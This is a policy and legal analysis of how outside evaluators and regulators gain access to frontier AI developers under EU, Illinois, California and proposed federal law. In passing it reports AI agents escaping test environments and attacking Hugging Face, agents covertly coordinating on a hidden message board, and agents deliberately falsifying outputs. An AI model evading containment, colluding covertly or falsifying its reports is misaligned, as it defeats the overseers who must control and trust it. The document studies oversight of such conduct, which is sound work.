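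Evaluators have even less protection than the people who talk to them. SB 53 covers the developer's employees, so it does not stop Larkfield from ending an evaluator's access over an awkward finding. The immunity under federal trade secret law, where it applies, protects only against trade secret claims. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter that listed protection from retaliation among its minimum conditions for outside evaluation.

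European law gives employers a way to close the gap. Under the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker who makes a qualifying disclosure to an outsider through an employer-authorized procedure is treated as having told the employer. The EU's whistleblower directive lets a company have a third party run its internal reporting channel, and it protects contractors' staff as well as the company's own employees. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. If Larkfield had offices in London and Dublin and named its embedded evaluator in a written reporting procedure for both, staff there who used it would probably have statutory protection.

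California's position is less certain. SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an internal process for anonymous reports, and a court might not regard a nonprofit's inbox as internal. A cautious drafter would have each report go at the same time to a covered employee with authority to investigate. The simplest protection is written permission for staff to discuss any risk with the evaluator. If Larkfield grants it, the company will have trouble arguing later that such a conversation was a breach of trust. Anthropic's encouragement to its employees is a step toward this, though a general encouragement is easier to withdraw or reinterpret than a contract clause.

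### Independence, and what the invitations produced

Critics' first concern is who chooses the evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that it comes at a cost. The footnote on the Hugging Face report is stronger evidence for this than outside criticism, because the investigators themselves described the effect on their drafting.

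Financial dependence is less of a concern for METR than for most outside evaluators. METR is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does use significant amounts of free tokens. Losing them would hurt, but losing access would hurt more, and no donor can replace that access.

Another complaint is that the teams are too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because a small team with an employee's access will get more documents than it can read. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, called the same grant of access the best news of his week. Krell's point about numbers is hard to dispute, but it is a reason to add evaluators,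 and the Hugging Face investigation shows that three people can find out a good deal if the question is narrow and the data are good.

Defenders can point to what the public learned through these invitations, including that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had used a hidden message board and that over 7% of the transcripts contained outputs the agents had deliberately falsified. The public also learned that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that the company had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. No American statute entitled METR to any of this. SB 53 relies mostly on what developers report about themselves, and the White House Accord gives auditors no right of access.

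The comparison makes the invitations look slightly better than they are. The companies issued them under intense public pressure, after a breach that the victim had already detected, and the inquiries that developers declined produced no reports to count. The successful inquiries also had important gaps. No outsider at OpenAI examined whether its repairs after the Hugging Face breach would work, because the agreement excluded the question.

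Evaluators appear to soften their verdicts less than critics might expect. METR published a finding that was uncomfortable for Anthropic while the company was preparing to go public. Cotra then said publicly that, based on METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The developers' influence is clearer in the choice of dates and questions and in the evidence that readers never see. METR also could not make Anthropic act on the threshold. McCandlish said only that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

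Anthropic has compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly accurate. By statute, federal examiners can look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot make them leave. Anthropic can end METR's access, subject to whatever notice the contract requires. However, bank examiners' reports are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them, whereas METR can tell the public what it concludes while it has access.

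## The European Commission's power to order access

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lets the European Commission order providers of general-purpose AI models to give access to a model whether or not they agree. METR, by contrast, works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let it in. The Commission, the EU's executive body, uses this power through its AI Office and could first do so on 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

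Until then the Commission had to rely on developers to offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had not gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company, although the UK AI Security Institute had already tested it.

### Requests for information and qualified alerts

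In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under *Article 91* of the Act. It can ask for the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company stays responsible for what they send. No outsider gets access to the company's systems at this stage, so the Commission has to rely on records the company selects, as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to rely on records that OpenAI selected.

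An evaluation goes further than a request for information, because officials or their experts examine the model themselves. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to check the provider's compliance, but only if the information obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. This second ground applies only to models the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, and it does not require an earlier request for information. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

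The systemic-risk ground is meant especially for cases that begin with a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. Under *Article 90*, it may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The alert must give the provider's point of contact, the facts and the panel's reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of the members must support it, which means at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

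The Commission does not have to act on an alert. It can also begin an evaluation without one, because Article 92 mentions alerts only as an example of what may lead to an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on the panel's behalf.

### What an access decision can demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, which programs use to send requests to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The Commission gave the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

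Article 2 of the regulation requires the Commission to specify the means, components, conditions and deadline in each access decision. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. At its broadest, it can include the model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is in use. It may extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach, and the wording allows more, so it can go further than Anthropic's grant to METR.

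The decision can also set a minimum speed and volume of access. The Commission could write a higher token limit into its decision, whereas the Hugging Face investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill when they needed a tenfold increase in theirs. Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A provider that can read the evaluators' prompts learns what they suspect and could adjust the model before the test is over. But disabling logs also makes it harder for the provider to notice if someone steals an evaluator's login and starts copying the model's weights. The regulation lets the Commission decide how to balance these risks in each case, and it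 requires outside experts to maintain their own security protocols.

The problem of several owners arises again when a developer rents its servers. The duty to give access falls on the model's provider, and a cloud company that only rents out servers is not the provider. If a decision covered the servers on which Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, runs its model, Larkfield would have to obtain the cloud company's consent or explain to the Commission why it could not.

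If Larkfield refuses to create an account, the experts have no right to get in some other way. The same is true of other forms of compelled access.

### Who can serve as an expert

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 92 requires those experts to meet the same standards as members of the scientific panel: expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

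The regulation gives the Commission three ways to find experts. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list of people who qualify, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's procurement rules. Direct appointment is by far the quickest, and panel members who voted for an alert will often understand the problem best. The regulation does not forbid appointing them, although a provider may well object to being examined by people who voted for the alert.

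Under Article 3, the Commission must consider several factors when it judges an expert's independence, including shared ownership, management, personnel or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission itself, and the expert's contracts with the provider concerned "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The expert must file a declaration of interests and stay independent for the whole appointment.

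A provider can object to an expert by submitting reasoned observations that the expert does not meet the criteria. It has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the point, which is a demanding standard, or if the expert's circumstances change or their security lapses. (The clause on termination refers to the wrong paragraph of the article, apparently a drafting slip.)

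Experts given this access must keep business secrets and other confidential information to themselves and are subject to the professional secrecy rule in the EU treaties. An expert who finds that a safeguard fails can tell the Commission, which decides what to make public. METR's staff at Anthropic have weaker rights of access but much stronger rights to speak about what they find.

### From an alert to a login

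Suppose Larkfield is based in California and sells its newest model to businesses in Europe. A member of the scientific panel finds that the model will plan a break-in to a hospital's network if the user describes the job as maintenance.

1. The panel votes. Thirty-four of the 60 members support an alert, and the panel sends the AI Office its test results, its reasons and Larkfield's contact details.
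2. The AI Office informs the AI Board and invites Larkfield to a structured dialogue, a discussion of its internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional. Larkfield says that it has fixed the problem.
3. The AI Office is not convinced. It consults the Board and opens an evaluation on the systemic-risk ground.
4. The Commission picks two panel members as experts. The first has declared that he advised a rival developer eight months earlier, and the Commission replaces him. Larkfield objects to the second because she once criticized the company in a newspaper. The Commission decides that one article does not prove she lacks objectivity, and keeps her.
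5. The Commission adopts an access decision. It asks for the model on sale in Europe and a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought of both, and a daily volume large enough for automated attacks. Larkfield must not log the experts' sessions and has 15 working days to comply. The regulation sets no standard period, so that number is the Commission's choice.
6. Larkfield's engineers open two named accounts, and the experts log in.

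The second expert may now test both versions, but she is not allowed to read Larkfield's internal messages because the decision does not mention them. If she sees signs that a real intruder is using the model against a hospital, she cannot switch anything off and has to report to the Commission, which can ask Larkfield to act. Neither the Act nor the regulation limits the total time from alert to login. A determined Commission might complete the process in a couple of months, but a dispute at each step could make it take much longer.

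### Evaluators who already work inside a developer

The Commission could save considerable time by appointing an evaluator who already knows a developer's systems, as METR knows Anthropic's, but the regulation makes this hard. An evaluator with a current contract for employee-like access has a relationship with the developer that the Commission must weigh under Article 3, and often also uses the developer's offices, laptops or free computing. The Commission would have to conclude that the evaluator was independent of the company, and defend that conclusion if the company, or a competitor with an interest in the outcome, challenged it in court.

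Contracts with other developers also count against a candidate. A pilot at OpenAI that ended early in 2027 could still count against an organization seeking an appointment at Anthropic early in 2028, because the Commission looks back at least 12 months and may go further. The rule is a sensible guard against capture, but it counts against the people with the most practice. Few organizations have tested the most advanced models from the inside, and nearly all of them did so under a contract with a developer. Candidates without such contracts come mainly from universities and public institutes, and the Commission will have to train some of them on the job.

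Even an evaluator whom the Commission accepted would have conflicting obligations, because the appointment would require them to report to the Commission while their contract with the developer would limit what they could pass on.

More simply, the Commission can use Article 91 to ask Anthropic for any information it needs to assess compliance. That should include the unredacted reports that embedded evaluators have written for the company. The Commission would not need to appoint the evaluator, and the redactions in the public version would not bind it. However, a developer that expects such requests may want its evaluators to put less in writing.

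The Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on using embedded evaluations to assess systemic risk. The Commission wants their views on who should qualify as an embedded evaluator, what evaluators should see, on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators need cooling-off periods between jobs. The call is about good practice and does not suggest that embedded evaluators would become the Commission's experts.

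### Refusal, fines and urgent measures

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €4 billion, the maximum is €120 million. The same limit applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer.

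Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can see the file under confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step, including a request for access, restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

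A single fine may not be enough to make a developer give an expert access, since a rich developer with something to hide could choose to pay it instead. Competition and platform law allow the Commission to charge a company for every day it refuses to comply. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in the sentence on calculating amounts, but never clearly grants the power to impose one, and a provider would certainly point this out.

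Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a provider that blocks the evaluation also blocks that measure. Withdrawal has no such condition, so the Commission could still request that the provider withdraw its model. If the provider offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

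Article 5 of the regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases. If the Commission sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and finds on first examination that the provider has broken the Act, it can order measures such as keeping a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This is the closest EU law comes here to containing an incident, but the provider's own staff carry out the order.

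The legal basis for interim measures is open to argument. They appear in a regulation that the Commission adopted to fill in procedural detail, but not in Articles 92 and 93. A provider could argue that the Commission has granted itself a power that the legislature withheld. The Commission has a decent answer in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), where the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation then in force did not mention them.

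### Providers abroad and their offices in Europe

The most advanced developers are American, but the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it, to whom the Commission can address its requests.

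The Commission can feasibly collect a fine from a company with European customers and subsidiaries, but it would find it harder to obtain model weights stored on a server in Texas. The American government imposed an export-control order on Anthropic in 2026 before settling with the company, and it could conceivably forbid a developer to show a European expert what the Commission has ordered it to show. Article 92 contains no exception for a provider facing such conflicting orders. The provider could argue that it had no choice, but it would have to persuade the Commission or a court, or else leave the European market.

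For general-purpose models, the Commission has no power to enter premises. A decision ordering access may call for internal access and access to hosting infrastructure, and an expert might in practice work in the provider's building, but only if the provider lets them in.

The rules differ for AI systems, the finished products built on models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. One example is a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

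For these systems, the new Article 75a (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows officials to enter the operator's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If someone obstructs them, the national authorities must help and can call the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. The AI Office can also appoint outside experts and auditors to help, though the article gives the right of entry to the Office's officials.

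Inspectors at Larkfield's Dublin office would find sales staff, lawyers and perhaps some engineers, but the training records would be in California. The inspection might still matter, because information collected under Article 75a may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, and that Act also contains the rules on models. If officials came to check a chatbot and found an email about an ignored test of the model, they could arguably use it in a case about the model. EU courts do not allow speculative searches, so the officials would need a real suspicion about the chatbot.

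### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives outside auditors a stronger right of access. It applies in full to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions, and they must not obstruct or influence the auditors' work. Auditors must not have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and their fee must not depend on the result.

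Under Article 69, the Commission can inspect the platform's premises, bring experts or auditors, and demand explanations of the platform's algorithms and data handling.

| Power | Who picks the outsider | What they can reach | Entry to premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92, for general-purpose models | Commission | Whatever the decision lists, up to weights and hosting infrastructure | None |
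| AI Act, Article 75a, for a developer's own AI systems | Commission | Records, systems and staff explanations | Officials may enter business premises in the EU |
| DSA, Article 37, for the largest platforms | The platform, which also pays | All relevant data | The platform must let auditors in |
| DSA, Article 69, for the largest platforms | Commission | Records, algorithms and staff explanations | Commission inspectors and their experts may enter |

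The DSA requires an audit every year, even when nobody suspects a problem, whereas an evaluation under the AI Act requires a reason, a consultation and a decision. But the platform chooses its DSA auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to please the platform so that it hires them again. An expert under the AI Act does not depend on the developer for work, and can examine the technology in more depth than most DSA auditors will.

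A model developer comes under the DSA only if it also runs a designated platform or search engine. A developer that only sells access to its model through an API is not covered, and no law in Europe requires it to have an annual audit like the DSA's. The AI Act uses private assessors, called notified bodies, for certain high-risk products, but not for general-purpose models.

### What the Code of Practice expects of providers

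The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice falls between evaluation by the Commission's experts and purely voluntary testing. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Providers that sign can use it to show that they meet the Act's obligations, and the rest have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta declined.

Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory should have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators need relevant expertise and adequate information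 security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

After release, a signatory should also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' chains of thought where available. Under a small safe harbour in the Code, a signatory promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test and publish in good faith, follow its disclosure procedure and leave user data alone. That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases where disclosure would materially increase the risk.

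"Adequate" access is vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Charnock and colleagues, proposes three levels to make it more precise. At the first, evaluators can only send prompts and read answers, and they receive minimal information about the model. At the second, they get partial access to its internals and substantial information. At the third, they get full access to its internals and comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues think the levels correspond to the different standards of access in the Code, but nobody has made them binding. An evaluator can still use them in a contract, where "level two" with a definition attached is more precise than "appropriate access".

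The Code does not itself give evaluators access to a provider's systems. Their authority still comes from a contract with the provider, and if the provider refuses access, evaluators cannot enforce the Code in court. The Commission can take the refusal into account, however, because Article 101 requires it to consider commitments under codes of practice when it sets a fine.

In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, describes testing of very capable models by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. The Act is less definite. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but the preamble allows the tests to be internal or independent and external. A provider that signed the Code would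 have trouble defending a release without any outside test, but one that did not sign could reasonably argue that good internal tests are enough.

### The first requests, and the dispute over unreleased models

The Commission used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. One set of requests covered safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to companies that had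 not published summaries of their training data.

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because under Article 75a, a company that receives a "simple request" about an AI system does not have to answer, though any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which governs models, does not distinguish simple requests from others. The provider must supply what the Commission asks for, so ignoring a letter because of its title would be a considerable risk.

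The AI Office's next requests, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, concerned the agents that had escaped from tests. Virkkunen told ECO that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the EU market, that is, supplies it for distribution or use in the course of business. The internal research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was not on sale. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply once a model gets out and affects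 the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

The official's reading is hard to reconcile with the text. A model that breaks into someone's server has affected the market, perhaps badly, but nobody has supplied it to a customer. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission. But that phrase describes a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI believed its agents were isolated.

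The Commission has a better argument, which is that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* attributes this argument to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the European market and must assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models. If a company uses the same defective test environment for the models it sells, the escape is evidence about whether it meets that duty. The preamble to the Act also exempts purely internal use of a model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The Commission could therefore argue that the exemption does not cover an unreleased model that a developer relies on to run its public service.

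This argument supports a request for information much better than an order for access. The Commission can ask OpenAI how it tests, and what went wrong in July, to judge the models on sale. But to give an expert access to the internal research model, it would need to show that OpenAI had placed that model on the EU market. The Commission may therefore be unable to order access to a developer's most dangerous model while the developer keeps it internal, when outsiders know least about it.

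In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any access decision under Article 92. It is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In July it appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

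The Commission's record under the DSA suggests that a first fine may not come soon. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission has supervised the largest platforms since April 2023, opened more than a dozen proceedings and reached 20 preliminary findings of a violation, but has fined only three companies: Temu, AliExpress and X. Critics call the Commission hesitant, and it answers that its decisions have to hold up in court.

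## Audit requirements in American statutes and bills

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of the most advanced AI developers. The developer must hire an auditor and give the auditor access to its records, and the state can seek a penalty if there is no audit. Unlike under the European Commission's method, no state official appoints the auditor or issues an access decision. The Illinois law resembles American securities law, which since the 1930s has required companies that sell shares to the public to hire accountants and publish audited accounts.

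When a law requires an AI developer to undergo an audit, the auditor can read files that the developer would rather keep private, but has no official power. The developer owes its duty under the law to the state, so only the state can enforce it.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement does not take effect until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

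The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. They and their affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that meets these criteria later has 90 days to hire an auditor. The Act sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028.

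The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, meaning the developer's written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must also report on new models and regularly send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks from internal use, and it may not make misleading statements about risk.

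Each developer writes its own framework. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, promises very little in its framework and keeps those promises, the auditor will have to report that it complied. The auditor must also assess Larkfield's internal controls in detail, which leaves room for criticism, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether Larkfield's models are safe.

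Illinois does not license auditors, but they must show competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accounting has many such standards and AI safety auditing has hardly any, so a big accounting firm that hires a few specialists may qualify more easily than a nonprofit with better specialists but no background in auditing. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result.

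The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. Test results, logs and policies clearly count as materials, but it is much less clear whether an interview with an engineer or an hour of sending prompts to the model does. The Illinois audit therefore gives a firm basis for inspecting, but not for the other three activities that need separate permission.

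Developers may also set security conditions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. They can make the auditor read documents on their premises, require confidentiality, and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. The clause does not require the restrictions to be reasonable or proportionate. But the Act requires auditors to follow auditing standards, which generally require them to document the evidence for their conclusions. So an auditor could argue that a complete ban on notes makes a lawful audit impossible.

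The signed report must describe any material departures from section 10, recommend improvements, and list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method, and the kind of information they reviewed. It need not mention what the developer refused to show the auditor. A reader might infer that from the information listed, but a careful auditor would state it explicitly.

The auditor has no right to publish anything. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Even on request, the two state offices are entitled only to a redacted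 version, so they depend on the developer's judgment about what to remove, much as readers of METR's reports do.

### If the developer refuses access

Suppose Larkfield commits in its framework to test every model for attempts to evade monitoring before its engineers use the model internally. The auditor asks for the test results of a model that the engineers have been using since March. Larkfield replies that the auditor reasonably needs only a two-page summary.

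The auditor cannot order Larkfield to produce the results and cannot sue under the Act, which creates no private right of action. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The penalty clause applies only to a developer that does not publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, does not have an audit, does not report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own framework. The clause does not mention refusing an auditor access.

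The Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit that the Act requires. That is a good argument because the access clause is in the same subsection as the audit duty. Larkfield would answer that it hired a qualified auditor and published the report. No court can settle the point before the duty begins in 2028.

Even if the Attorney General won, the penalty could not exceed $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. The Act does not provide for a court order to open the files. The Attorney General would also first have to learn of the refusal, and confidentiality terms may bar the auditor from reporting it.

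Larkfield's employees have little protection if they try to help the auditor. The Act's whistleblower section closely follows California's SB 53, and neither protects reports to private outsiders such as auditors. An engineer who tells the auditor where to find the missing results would be better protected by telling the Attorney General at the same time.

The auditor's best protection is its contract with Larkfield, which can repeat the statutory right of access, define "materials" to include staff and systems, and allow the auditor to report a refusal to the Attorney General. If Larkfield then refused access, it would breach the contract, but a court would be more likely to award damages than to order cooperation, as with private evaluators.

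Larkfield could also dismiss a persistent auditor and hire another. A company listed on an American stock exchange that changes its accountants must tell investors within days and disclose any recent disagreements with the former accountants. The Illinois act has no such rule. This seems a serious omission, because dismissing an auditor is the simplest way to end awkward questions.

### Free computing credits as a financial interest

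*California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article carried by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, discusses METR's $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI alongside the question of who should qualify to check AI developers. In Illinois, the question would be whether an auditor who accepts such credits has a financial interest in the developer.

The Illinois General Assembly did not define the term. In ordinary auditing practice it refers to things like shares and loans, whose value to the auditor depends on how the client fares. Credits that the auditor spends on the audit itself do not fit that description well, because no credits are left once the work ends. The Act also allows developers to pay auditors and does not require payment in cash. On the most natural reading, Larkfield could give its auditor credits for the audit without breaking the rule.

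Credits that the auditor can keep for other research are harder to defend, because Larkfield can make this asset worthless by closing the account. Top-ups at Larkfield's discretion are also a problem, since an auditor who will need more credits later has a reason to please Larkfield. A contract can avoid most of these problems by fixing the amount in advance, limiting the credits to the audit and cancelling any left at the end.

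### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit. The RAISE Act also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar, except that Illinois requires an audit. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. SB 53 does require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but a company that makes little use of them can do this in a short paragraph.

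On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate auditors but still do not require anyone to have an audit.

CalMatters' text of *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to set out by January 2028 how an auditor can become an independent verification organization (IVO), a body that the state recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses reasonable market rates, but no payment may depend on the findings. The agency must also create procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. The statute expressly does not require any developer to engage an IVO. The sponsor's press release, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

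Earlier versions gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. In one, certification would have been a defence in lawsuits over harm the model caused. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. The change is fair to injured people, who would otherwise have had to overcome a certificate that the developer paid for, but it leaves developers with less to gain from hiring an IVO.

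The other law, *AB 1405* (2026, text from CalMatters), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes checking whether a developer has followed its published framework, because SB 53 requires developers to follow theirs, but probably not evaluations that only measure what a model can do.

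AB 1405's independence rules are stricter than Illinois's. A registered auditor may not take on an audit if any financial, business, employment or other relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself. Regular gifts of computing credits for an evaluator's other projects could fail that test even if they are not a financial interest under Illinois's rules. Auditors may not check their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have recently worked for a developer, so this last rule will narrow the pool of people an auditor can assign.

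AB 1405 also requires something missing from the Illinois report: the auditor must describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. But the report goes only to the company that ordered it, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The state can remove auditors from the registry for breaking the rules, after giving them notice and a chance to correct the violation.

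Under either law, an auditor still needs a contract to see Larkfield's systems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, sees the laws as a "first step" towards a system with more required audits, CIO Dive reports. Before then, the laws could affect audits that Illinois already requires. If Larkfield publishes one framework for both states, an auditor who checks it for Illinois in 2029 may well need to be on the California registry.

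### The FRONTIER Act and its annual audit

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is still a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. Its first cosponsors included the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

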